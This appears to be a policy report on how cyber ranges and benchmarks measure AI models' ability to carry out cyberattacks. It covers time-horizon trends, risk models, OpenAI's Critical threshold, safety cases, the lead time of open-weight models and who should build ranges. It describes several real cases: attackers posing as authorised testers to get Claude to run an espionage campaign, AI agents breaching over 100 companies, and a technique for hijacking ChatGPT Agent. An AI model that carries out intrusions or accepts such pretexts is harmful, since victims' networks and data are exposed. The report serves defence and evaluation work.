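Current attack tools are also easy to notice. Google's analysts say the tools criminals use "trade stealth for velocity", meaning they work fast but leave traces. This is consistent with the noisy agents in the defended ranges and the lack of progress on Irregular's evasion tests.

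But an attacker can choose targets that nobody is monitoring. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the US think tank IAPS, points to hospitals and schools, frequent targets that may lack the money to keep up. Even organisations with monitoring may have the wrong kind, like the basic alerting system that missed the agent on AISI's cloud platform. The fifth premise is therefore weak for a bank with a night shift of analysts and much stronger for a small manufacturer with two administrators.

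### More harm than attackers already cause

If the criminals would have hired a human hacker to steal the same drawings, the AI has changed their costs but not the harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a comparison of AI companies' safety rules, cites an estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. AI could therefore add $50 billion a year without a detectable change in the total. The estimate also leaves out stolen intellectual property, so the theft of the pump drawings would add only the cost of cleaning up.

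In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose measuring how much AI lowers the cost of an attack. They compare this to measuring inflation. Economists track the price of a fixed basket of goods, and the researchers would track the cost of a basket of typical attacks.

The method has four steps. Researchers first choose common and damaging types of attack, such as phishing or attacks that use unknown software flaws, and divide each into stages. DeepMind based its choice of attacks partly on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Researchers then look for bottlenecks, the stages that attackers find hardest because they require a lot of time, labour or knowledge, or are hard to repeat against many targets. Next, they design tests for those stages. Finally, they estimate how much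 a model reduces the resources needed for each stage and combine the results into one score.

Suppose it costs the criminals $10,000 to steal the pump drawings without AI. They pay $500 for access to the laptop, $1,500 for labour to explore the network, $7,000 to a specialist who can break into the backup server, and $1,000 to get the drawings out and cover their tracks. A model that cuts the cost of exploring the network by 90% saves them $1,350, while one that cuts the cost of breaking into the backup server by 90% saves them $6,300 and may make the crime worthwhile for groups that couldn't afford it before. The difference is greater for a group that doesn't know any specialist, because it couldn't have carried out the attack at any price.

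Two models that both complete a range usually get the same result, even if one would save an attacker more time or money. To measure that saving, an evaluator would need to know how much time and money each stage takes a human attacker, and such figures are hard to get. Rodriguez and colleagues report their own results as success rates rather than savings.

Those results are now out of date. They came from an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was allowed only 30 commands per attempt and solved 12 of 50 challenges, including none of the 12 hard ones. It solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and similar skills but only about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities, partly because the former required fewer long sequences of exact commands. In Irregular's 2026 tests, by contrast, Astra was far better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at evasion. The two sets of tasks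 differ, but the comparison suggests that bottlenecks can move within two years. Tests that concentrate on an old bottleneck may miss the one that still limits attackers.

### From test scores to expected losses

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues that a model's score on a benchmark is not a measure of risk. The most detailed attempt to connect them comes from the research organisation SaferAI and its partners. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each calculates an expected annual loss:

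expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 groups each attack four companies like the pump maker every year, succeed 10% of the time and cause $2 million of damage per success. The expected annual loss is $40 million. If AI brings in 20% more groups, lets each make 50% more attempts and raises the chance of success to 15%, the loss becomes $108 million. A range could help estimate only the last change, which alone would raise the loss to $60 million.

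Murray and colleagues further break down an attack's chance of success by stage. Experts then imagine an AI that can solve a particular benchmark task and all the easier ones, and estimate how it would change each number. The tasks come from Cybench and from BountyBench, which is based on real software vulnerabilities. A computer combines the estimates by drawing thousands of random values from the experts' ranges.

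In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss. But the nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the rest, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts. In the one scenario that both assessed, the humans expected far larger increases in loss than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times larger. The two falls in expected loss, for elite espionage and ransomware against large companies, may be partly artificial, because Claude tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the rare but very large losses from the average.

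The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chances of success, partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. Even so, a better range would reduce uncertainty about the chances of success, where it is already smallest. Surveys of criminals' behaviour and records of insurance claims might do more to improve the estimate of total harm. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and publish them mainly so that experts can see where they disagree.

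### OpenAI's Critical threshold

AI companies mostly avoid such calculations and instead set thresholds for what a model can do. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find unknown vulnerabilities of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them. A model also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

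A range provides little evidence about the first condition, because that condition concerns many real systems and one simulated company uses only a few products. An agent may also get through a range by using stolen passwords and configuration mistakes, without finding a flaw in any product. Tests on large numbers of real products, such as Irregular's FrontierCyber, are much more relevant.

Ranges are better suited to the second condition, though only some of them can test it. Completing The Last Ones isn't enough, because its designers planted the weaknesses and didn't try to harden the network. Finding an unplanned route through a hardened network, as in Zero Energy, is strong evidence that a model can devise its own strategy from a general goal. But if the agent starts inside the network, it hasn't carried out a complete attack. A range would test nearly everything in the second condition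 if the agent started outside, all standard protections were on and the designers hadn't planted a route.

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had. Its evidence concerned vulnerabilities and exploits, and included working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system and a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI reported no range result, so its case rests mainly on the first condition.

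That case is plausible but incomplete. One browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, though OpenAI may have tested others. Experts led the tests of both, and OpenAI doesn't explain how much they helped. This matters because the condition rules out human intervention. But waiting for proof would have been risky, since it could have delayed the stronger safeguards that follow from the Critical label.

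Both conditions concern only what the model can do, so a model can be Critical even if attackers can't obtain it or defenders always stop it. OpenAI's safeguards are meant to make the third premise false for a model that satisfies the first two.

### What failure can establish

If a model fails a range, its developer may want to argue that it is safe to release. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, sets out how such an argument could work. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The template is for an inability argument, meaning an argument that a model couldn't cause the harm even with no safeguards.

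The developer starts with the claim that the AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and replaces it step by step with claims that are easier to test. The developer first lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a type of attack and a target. For each risk model, the developer picks proxy tasks that stand in for the real attack, decides how to test the AI model on them, and reports the results. Every step depends on an assumption, for example that the list of risk models is complete or that the tasks represent real attacks. Under the template, developers also state defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail.

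A model's failure on a range is weak support for this argument. The template uses the easiest ways of causing harm, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. A 32-step attack on a company is one of the harder ones. A model could fail it every time and still write convincing phishing messages, or find one flaw that a human attacker then uses. The developer would first need to show that the model fails at simple tasks, and current models do well on those.

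Several other assumptions are doubtful. The budget may have been too small or the scaffold too weak, as the difference between ARTEMIS and CyAgent shows. If the range had no planted route, there may have been nothing to find. The agent also worked alone, while real attackers can take over when it gets stuck, so Goemans and colleagues include human uplift experiments among the possible tests. Most of these problems would make the model look less dangerous than it is.

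The conclusion can also go out of date. Goemans and colleagues want developers to monitor for new kinds of attack after release and revise the safety case when circumstances change. They ask for more foresight when the model is open-weight, because a developer can't recall it. RAND's two studies show how quickly a finding can go out of date. In January 2026 people using AI chatbots still nearly always failed the harder challenges, but by April agents could solve them.

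*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that developers can't avoid these problems by reasoning from a model's design, because modern AI is too opaque. Evidence about its behaviour has to come from tests. Inability arguments are strongest for models that fail easy tasks by a wide margin despite a large budget and expert help, which isn't true of any model that nearly completes a range.

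### Attacks by real adversaries

Documented attacks offer a way to check the argument without going through every premise. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* (2025), the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, mostly with ordinary open-source tools. People approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack and deciding what data to take.

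A year later, the security researcher Snorre Fagerland watched a Chinese-speaking hacker use AI agents to attack online shops in the US, Canada, Australia and Japan. He says in NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* that the hacker's instructions totalled fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at more than 100 companies, usually after about 23 hours.

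| Premise | Spying campaign, 2025 | Website attacks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers obtain the model | They told Claude that it was doing authorised security tests | The hacker apparently used DeepSeek and Claude Code |
| They run the operation | Skilled people supervised it | One person gave brief instructions |
| Defenders don't stop it | A few intrusions succeeded | Roughly one site in twelve fell |
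| It causes additional harm | No published estimate of losses | Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took |

Together the cases give good support to the third and fourth premises. The hacker spent about $5,000 on tokens, or $50 per success, which is similar to what AI attacks on ranges cost. But a public website is an easier target than a company's internal network. SharkNinja, one of the affected companies, said the hacker had reached only a separate site with product support information.

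Harm can occur even when the first premise is false. Claude took part in the spying campaign seven months before AISI reported the first completion of The Last Ones. Human supervisors could make up for its weaknesses, which included inventing passwords, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025). The website attacks show that a low success rate, which a small range test could easily miss, can be enough to cause harm when an attacker has more than a thousand targets.

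In November 2026 Google described a case with even less human involvement. Its analysts found a server running a group of agents that compared software before and after security updates, worked out what the updates had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it without a person taking part. Three days before Google's report, the FBI had warned in a public message that ARTEX, a free attack tool, lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks*, 2026). The FBI's claim agrees with RAND's second study, though neither source gives a success rate for such people.

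These cases are not a representative sample. Fagerland and Google's analysts found their cases because the attackers had left their systems exposed, so more careful attackers may be missing. The organisations reporting the attacks also sell AI or security services and benefit from attention to the threat. Evidence that AI is increasing total harm is still limited. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025, but that month could be unusual, and the count doesn't show how many involved AI.

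Some of the extra harm may also come from attacks that don't work. After the makers of PHP, a common programming language for websites, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of AI-written exploits for those flaws appeared online. None worked, but security staff had to check each one. A range would have scored them all as failures.

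## When a result gives early warning

Incidents are the surest evidence that AI has made cyberattacks worse, but they come too late for the victims. A range result could be a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before the harm and early enough for people to act. To count as one, a measurement has to meet four conditions.

To give early warning, a test result has to change before the harm occurs, and early enough to leave time to respond. If the pump maker needs five months to replace its backup server, a score that rises three months before criminals gain the same ability comes too late for that repair. The result also has to be linked to the harm, so that a higher score means successful attacks on real companies are more likely. Finally, the score needs room to rise, because a test that the best models already pass every time can't measure any further improvement.

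### Incident counts and thresholds

Counts of incidents and financial losses are lagging measures. They record harm directly, so nobody has to argue about whether they are linked to it, but they include an attack only after the victim has noticed it and someone has reported it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Such attacks can warn similar organisations, and evaluators can later check whether test scores rose beforehand, but the victims needed a warning months earlier.

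Threshold tests have a different weakness because they show only whether a model has crossed a line. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol still had that label in the summer. Anyone who followed only the labels would have seen no change for months, and then a move to Critical on 1 September. OpenAI did give some notice in August, when it said it couldn't rule out the higher level. Both Astra models are now Critical, according to Diario TI. That is the highest level, so the label can't show that the newer model is much faster.

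Thresholds are still useful for committing a company to act at a particular point, for instance by adding safeguards. If the company also publishes the score behind each label, outsiders can see how quickly its models are approaching the threshold.

### Five measures compared

The measures used to score puzzles and ranges meet the four conditions to very different degrees.

| Measure | Moves before the harm | Link to the harm | Time to respond | Room to rise |
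|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF scores | Early | Weak, since puzzles test single skills | Long | Little for the best models |
| Time horizon | Early | Weak, since it rests on the same puzzles | Long, if the trend holds | Almost none in AISI's suite |
| Range steps | Fairly early | Moderate | Perhaps months | Little on The Last Ones |
| Completion rate | Late | Strong | Short | None on Zero Energy |
| Cost per success | Only after the first success | Strong while cost limits attackers | Short | Can keep falling |

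CTF scores rose first. A model solved one of AISI's expert-level puzzles in the spring or early summer of 2025, most of a year before any model completed The Last Ones. But a reader could not have known from that result whether a model would complete a whole attack in one year or five.

The number of range steps a model completes gives a later but more specific warning. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones without completing it, which showed that models could already get well into the attack. By July 2026 the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, according to CAISI, so the average can rise by only 3.5 more.

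The completion rate stays at zero until a model can get past the last obstacle, and it may then rise quickly. It also gave no warning of the Chinese spying campaign that used Claude, in which people made up for the model's weaknesses.

The measures that change earliest tend to be furthest from a real attack, so an evaluator needs several measures. A time horizon can inform plans that take a year, step counts can show what the next model might manage, and completion rates and costs show what attackers could do with today's models.

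### AISI's cyber time horizon

AISI calculates a model's 80% time horizon from its success rates on the narrow suite and the time an expert would need for each task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes. This figure applies only to tasks like those in the suite and to attempts of at most 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps the token limit low so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that the results understate what the models can do.

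To measure the rate of progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. If the horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months:

horizon = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that *d* was eight months. DSIT, the UK's technology department, made this public in December in a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 AISI's internal estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. A horizon of one hour would take two years to reach eight hours at the old rate, but only about 14 months at the new one. A company that had planned on the old rate would therefore have about ten months less to prepare than it thought.

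The revision may be due partly to the choice of period. The 4.7-month trend begins in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AISI's post doesn't give a starting date for the eight-month trend. But the faster rate doesn't depend on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results on software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

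AISI published the 4.7-month estimate in May, three months after making it. By then it had also tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which did much better than either trend predicted, so the estimate was already out of date when the public saw it. Ministers may have known sooner, since AISI says it tracks the rate to help governments prepare, but the pump maker's administrators would have relied on the eight-month figure until May.

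AISI couldn't measure how far Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were above the trend because the longest puzzle in the suite takes an expert only 12 hours. Mythos Preview had a perfect record on the six longest puzzles. GPT-5.5 nearly matched it, always solving five of them within the token limit and solving the sixth when the limit was removed. A model with a horizon of 15 hours and one with a horizon of 150 hours would get almost the same scores on this suite. AISI ran out of long tasks during some of the largest jumps it had seen and couldn't tell whether they were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

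Requiring 80% success delays the warning, because criminals who can attack many companies don't need a model that succeeds that often. A horizon measured at 20% success would pass any given task length sooner, but it would also reach the suite's longest tasks sooner.

Longer puzzles would give results some room to rise again, but AISI would have to time experts on tasks that last for days, and it has few human times even for its six longest tasks. Ranges are long enough, but in May AISI had only two, too few to estimate a horizon. Zero Energy can't help yet because it has no estimate of how long a human would take.

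### The open-weight gap

The time-horizon trend follows the most capable models, which in AISI's tests have always been closed. To measure how far open-weight models lag behind, AISI matches each one with a closed model that performs similarly and compares their release dates. AISI describes the gap as "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the better closed models.

| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Gap |
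|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's puzzles | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI's puzzles | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's ranges | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar gap for a newer model, GLM-5.3, using an index of cyber ability from the research organisation Epoch AI.

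The size of the gap depends on what the evaluator compares. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged one step more than Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. But its single completion came only three months after AISI reported the first completion by any model. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 hadn't caught up on the most serious kind of exploit, which is running code of its choice on the target. It did this in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did it in 20 on average.

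Easy tests can make the gap between open-weight and closed models look smaller than it is. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that two open-weight models matched or beat five closed ones at finding planted flaws in websites. The security firm that ran the test put 14 flaws in each set of websites. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run, or about 13, while GLM-5.3 and the best closed model each found 86%, or about 12. Scores this close to the maximum can't show how far apart the models would be on a harder test.

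The evaluation company Vals compared AI models on two simulated networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED article. An OpenAI model available only to approved users met about 81% of the goals, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder scenario, the models had to break into one company and use it to reach another. OpenAI's model met 27 of the 31 goals there, and DeepSeek's met 21. For a company worried about this kind of intrusion, the gap in the harder scenario is the relevant one.

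### Calculating the lead time

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. Adding AISI's gap of four to seven months gives an open-weight model of similar ability between January and April 2027. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh cites a gap of four to six months, which would point to the first quarter of 2027, but he expects such a model at some point during the year.

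The wider range is sensible because AISI warns that its measured gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Astra is more recent than both. The gap shows how long ago the best closed models were as good as today's open-weight ones, but a forecast depends on how long open-weight models will take to match today's closed ones.

Suppose closed models gain one point a month on some test, and open-weight models follow five months behind. In April, a new closed model scores six points above that trend. The open-weight models match February's closed model in July, so the measured gap is still five months. But at one point a month, they won't match April's model until the following March, 11 months after its release. The delay could be shorter than five months if open-weight developers quickly learn how to reproduce the jump.

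A cautious company would therefore prepare for January, though the model may arrive much later. But it can't use the whole gap for repairs, because someone first has to evaluate the closed model and publish the result. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November and published the result on 1 December, about two weeks after the model's release. It published GPT-6 Astra's result the same day, about three months after that model's release.

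Suppose the pump maker needs two weeks for quick repairs, such as changing old passwords and protecting administrators' accounts, and 20 weeks for slow ones, such as replacing the backup server and dividing the network properly. In the table, which gives all figures in weeks, a fast report appears three weeks after the model's release and a slow one appears after 13, roughly as long as the report on GPT-6 Astra took. The split between evaluation and publication time is an assumption.

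| | 7-month gap, fast report | 7-month gap, slow report | 4-month gap, fast report | 4-month gap, slow report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight gap | 30 | 30 | 17 | 17 |
| Evaluation | −1 | −4 | −1 | −4 |
| Publication | −2 | −9 | −2 | −9 |
| Time left for repairs | 27 | 17 | 14 | 4 |
| Spare time after quick repairs | 25 | 15 | 12 | 2 |
| Spare time after slow repairs | 7 | −3 | −6 | −16 |

The company can finish the quick repairs in every case, but it can finish the slow ones only if the gap is long and the report is fast. Evaluators can't control the gap, but they can publish sooner, which in this example gives the company ten more weeks. Testing before release can save more time, although Ghanem says AISI often has only a short time to do it.

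Starting the slow repairs when the trend becomes clear would be safer than waiting for a range result. In an open letter, the UK government similarly advised business leaders to plan for AI capabilities to increase rapidly over the next year.

The calculation doesn't apply to newly discovered flaws. In its assessment of the AI threat up to 2027, the NCSC says the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation has already shrunk to days, and it expects AI to reduce it further. Haigh now wants organisations to fix flaws in internet-facing systems within hours. A company can't predict the next flaw from a range result, but the result can give it a reason to learn to install updates that quickly before the flaw appears.

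Harm could begin after an open-weight model arrives, because criminals may need weeks or months to put it to use. It could also begin before January, because some criminals already misuse closed models despite the safeguards.

### The Zero Energy forecast

AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but one did the first time AISI used the range. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, as quoted by Engadget.

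A single wrong forecast is weak evidence against a forecasting method, since someone who is 90% confident should be wrong one time in ten. But AISI missed more than once. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian report on the announcement, adds that progress in 2026 was faster than AISI forecast, even though the institute kept raising its forecasts. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest that AISI corrected for each surprise without allowing enough for the next one.

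The router error makes the forecast harder to judge, because AISI was presumably thinking of the network it had designed. The forecast was wrong for the range AISI ran, but nobody knows whether a 2026 model could have solved the intended version.

Several earlier results could have made a forecaster less confident that the range would hold.

| Date in 2026 | Earlier signal | Reason to doubt it at the time |
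|---|---|---|
| May | Two models exceeded both time-horizon trends | The tasks were short puzzles |
| May | Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's ranges | Designers had planted the routes |
| July | A model found an unplanned five-step route through AISI's own platform | It started with an ordinary user's access |
| August | OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical | The evaluations were preliminary |
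| September | Astra scored 59% on Irregular's long scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra had no success against fully hardened targets |

The July result was probably the most relevant, because finding an unplanned route through a carefully run system is very close to what Zero Energy required. The September results were the strongest evidence about Astra itself, but they would have helped only if AISI was still updating its forecast then.

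The right signals are easy to pick out afterwards. Irregular's finding about hardened targets and its flat evasion scores could have supported AISI's prediction. AISI could test its foresight more fairly by recording, before it runs the next version of Zero Energy, which signals it is relying on and how likely it thinks a success is. A probability would also be more useful to the pump maker than a yes or no. Even a 20% chance of a solution in 2026 might have justified starting the slow repairs early.

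The completion rate on Zero Energy would have given almost no warning. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's July model, failed every attempt. If the range had been ready in the summer and AISI had run it on each new OpenAI model, the rate would have risen from 0% to 100% in about two months.

Partial progress might have been more informative. If the records of Sol's failed runs show that it often took over the corporate forest, tripwires there would have given useful warning. If Sol made no progress, AISI would have needed an easier range to get early warning. Infosecurity Magazine quotes AISI as saying it has built "a series of harder ranges" since April, with Zero Energy the hardest so far. Results from the other ranges could show whether the models improved steadily or all at once.

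The Straits Times reports that AISI now says there is "currently no evidence" that the acceleration will slow down. But AISI's tests could hardly show a slowdown even if one had begun, because its puzzles are nearly saturated and its hardest range is solved every time.

### Cost after every run succeeds

On Zero Energy, the published results for the two Astra models now differ mainly in cost and time. The median cost per run is $429 with the older model and $168 with the newer one, so a group with $10,000 could pay for 23 runs with the older model or 59 with the newer one. Cost can keep falling after the completion rate reaches 100%, so it can still show progress.

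Falling cost is less closely linked to harm once tokens are no longer the main expense. The criminals who want the pump drawings also pay $500 for access to the laptop, so a median attack costs them $929 with GPT-6 Astra and $668 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If the price of a run fell by another 90%, to about $17, they would save only another $151. For a group that attacks 1,000 companies and doesn't have to buy access, the same fall would cut the cost from $168,000 to about $17,000. Falling cost is a better warning of attacks on many companies than of a theft from one.

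Costs can also fall because of a price cut, with no change in the model's ability. Evaluators can distinguish a price cut from a change in ability by publishing token counts alongside costs. Help Net Security gives a token count for GPT-6.2 Astra, which implies a cost of about $2.30 per million tokens, but it gives none for GPT-6 Astra, so its figures don't show how much of the saving came from a more efficient model.

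The fall in median time from 42.6 hours to 15.4 also matters because it leaves defenders less time to react. According to Diario TI, Haigh thinks such attacks would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time. If the pump maker's administrators check their alerts at nine every morning, an attack lasting 42.6 hours will always span at least one check, but one lasting 15.4 hours can start at five in the afternoon and finish before half past eight the next morning.

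For criminals without access to Astra, the more relevant figure is the lowest cost of completing a given range with an open-weight model. Mediafax reports that an attempt in Vals's test cost $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with OpenAI's model. An open-weight model could therefore become the cheapest way to carry out an attack while it is still less reliable than the best closed models. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. That result is a starting point for tracking the lowest cost, but a very rough one, because it is compatible with a cost per success anywhere from 2.5 to more than 50 times the price of an attempt.

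## Who should build the ranges

In the pump maker's timetable, a fast report left ten more weeks for repairs than a slow one. Who builds the range, who runs the models on it and who checks the results all affect how soon a report appears and how much companies should trust it.

### Five jobs

The work consists of five jobs, which can be split between organisations. The first is choosing the threats, for example deciding to test theft from small manufacturers before attacks on banks. The second is building the network, and the third is running the models on it with their safeguards off. The fourth is checking the result, which means reading the records for cheating, looking for faults in the range and judging how far the result applies to real companies. The fifth is deciding whether the developer may release the model, with which safeguards, and what other companies should do in response.

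| Job | What it needs most | Who did it for Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the threats | Knowledge of real attacks | AISI, in consultation with the NCSC |
| Building the network | Engineering skill, secrecy | AISI and SpecterOps |
| Running the models | Access without safeguards, speed, safe operation | AISI |
| Checking the result | Independence, reproducibility | AISI |
| Deciding what follows | Independence, authority | OpenAI for the release, the NCSC for advice to companies |

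Checking is the weak point. AISI was open about the faults it found, but it was examining its own test, and its review before the test had missed the router error. A reviewer who had no part in the design might have probed the boundary instead of trusting the plan. After its July incident, AISI promised an independent review by METR. A similar review of each new range would take little work compared with five months of building.

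Some of the qualities in the table conflict. Outsiders can't easily reproduce a test on a secret range, and an evaluator close enough to a developer to get its models early may find it awkward to criticise them. A government institute with no commercial interest in a model may still lack political independence if it answers to a minister who wants good news.

### Five kinds of builder

The ratings below are judgements from a handful of examples, since nobody has measured these institutions against one another.

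| | Government institute | AI developer | Specialist firm | University | Military or national laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of real attacks | Strong with a cyber agency's help | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Probably strong |
| Access without safeguards | By agreement | Full, for its own models | Through customers | Mostly open-weight models | By agreement |
| Independence | Commercially strong | Weak | Depends on who pays | Strong | Politically weak |
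| Engineering skill | Strong but scarce | Strong | Strong | Varies | Probably strong |
| Speed | Moderate | Fast | Fast | Moderate | Unknown |
| Secrecy of tasks | Strong | Strong towards outsiders | Strong if tasks are new | Weak if it publishes | Strong |
| Reproducibility | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong if it publishes | Weak |
| Safe operation | Mixed record | Mixed record | Mixed record | Little public record | Little public record |

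A government institute has no model to sell, and it can ask its national cyber agency what attackers are doing. It can also get early access to models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with both governments' institutes, and AISI reports that the UK government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include a commitment to work with the institute.

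Governments lack people to build ranges because, in Ghanem's view, those who could are busy defending real networks. Similarly, he says, companies seldom keep a good test copy of their own systems because engineers would rather spend the time securing the original. The shortage is worse for industrial equipment. In the University of Bristol's *Bristol cyber security start-up recognised for tackling critical infrastructure threats*, Professor Rashid says that plenty of people can test websites or office networks, but very few can test the systems that run power plants and waterworks. A government that hires one of these specialists to simulate a power station may leave a real one less protected. Some of the work does help defenders, because the records of an AI attack on a range show security teams what such an attack looks like.

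AI developers can test a model before outsiders know it exists, and they know best how to get good results from it. OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra Critical three months before AISI published the Zero Energy result, which Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) describes as support for that label. Waiting for the government's evidence would have delayed OpenAI's stronger safeguards by three months.

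A developer that tests its own model could be biased in either direction, because a frightening result can delay a launch and an impressive one can attract customers. Blind spots may be the more practical problem. OpenAI reports that a CAISI team found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The flaws looked useless to an attacker until the team combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. The team was testing the product's security, not a model's hacking ability, but the case shows that a second group with different skills can find problems the developer missed.

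Specialist firms are probably best placed to build the network itself. SpecterOps says its scenarios come from attacks its staff have carried out in clients' real networks. It offers dozens of ready-made scenarios and can host several ranges at once, so a customer doesn't have to wait five months for a range.

Developers are often customers of the firms that test their models, and a firm that embarrasses a developer may lose its next contract. SpecterOps advertises a proving ground with no bias towards any vendor, but it has a partnership with OpenAI. Irregular's report of a sharp rise in GPT-6 Astra's offensive ability is only weak evidence of its independence, because OpenAI was calling the model Critical at about the same time. A case in which the firm and the developer disagreed would be a better test. Governments could reduce firms' dependence on developers by collecting the fees from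 developers and choosing the firms themselves.

Ready-made scenarios also have a less obvious drawback. If a developer has already used one to improve its model, a government that buys the same scenario will be testing the model on material it was improved with.

Liu and colleagues argue that emerging risks are hard to spot early because few people have access to realistic ranges, so nobody routinely tests new models on them. Universities can help by publishing the ranges they build, but they usually have to work with open-weight models or with closed ones that may refuse, as Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes did in the Fudan team's tests. They also take on duties they may not expect. The agents in those tests found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program, and whoever runs such a test has to make sure the software's developers learn about it.

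Some universities already own ranges for training people. Route Fifty's *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI* (2026) describes a four-day exercise at the University of Cincinnati's Ohio Cyber Range Institute, where the National Guard, state agencies and companies practised defending against simulated attacks. Institutes like this have equipment and experienced staff, but they would need to redesign their training ranges to rank AI attackers.

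There is little public evidence on military and national laboratories. They probably know a lot about real attacks and are used to keeping secrets. SimSpace (2025), which sells ranges, names US Cyber Command as a user, but a press release doesn't show that the command tests AI attackers there. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory helped develop an AI testbed called Mjölnir, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. Energy companies upload a model and attack it to see whether it leaks information or can be manipulated, so the testbed measures how well a model withstands attacks rather than how well it carries them out.

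A military evaluator may also have a reason to withhold a strong result, since it might want to use the ability itself. Whatever the evaluator's motives, a classified finding would give the pump maker no warning. These laboratories may be most useful for ranges that imitate power stations and other industrial sites, where expertise is scarcest, as long as someone publishes at least the scores.

### Open and secret tasks

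Publishing a range lets other people check it, but also lets models learn it. Solutions to AgentCyberRange will probably spread into training data, even if no developer sets out to cheat. Changing the passwords for each attempt doesn't help if a model has learned where the designers tend to hide things.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI testing with car safety, where US government researchers crash cars, share the data and set standards. Publishing a crash test does little harm, because a manufacturer that prepares for it usually makes a safer car. But a developer that trains a model on a published range may get a higher score that is no better a measure of what the model could do elsewhere.

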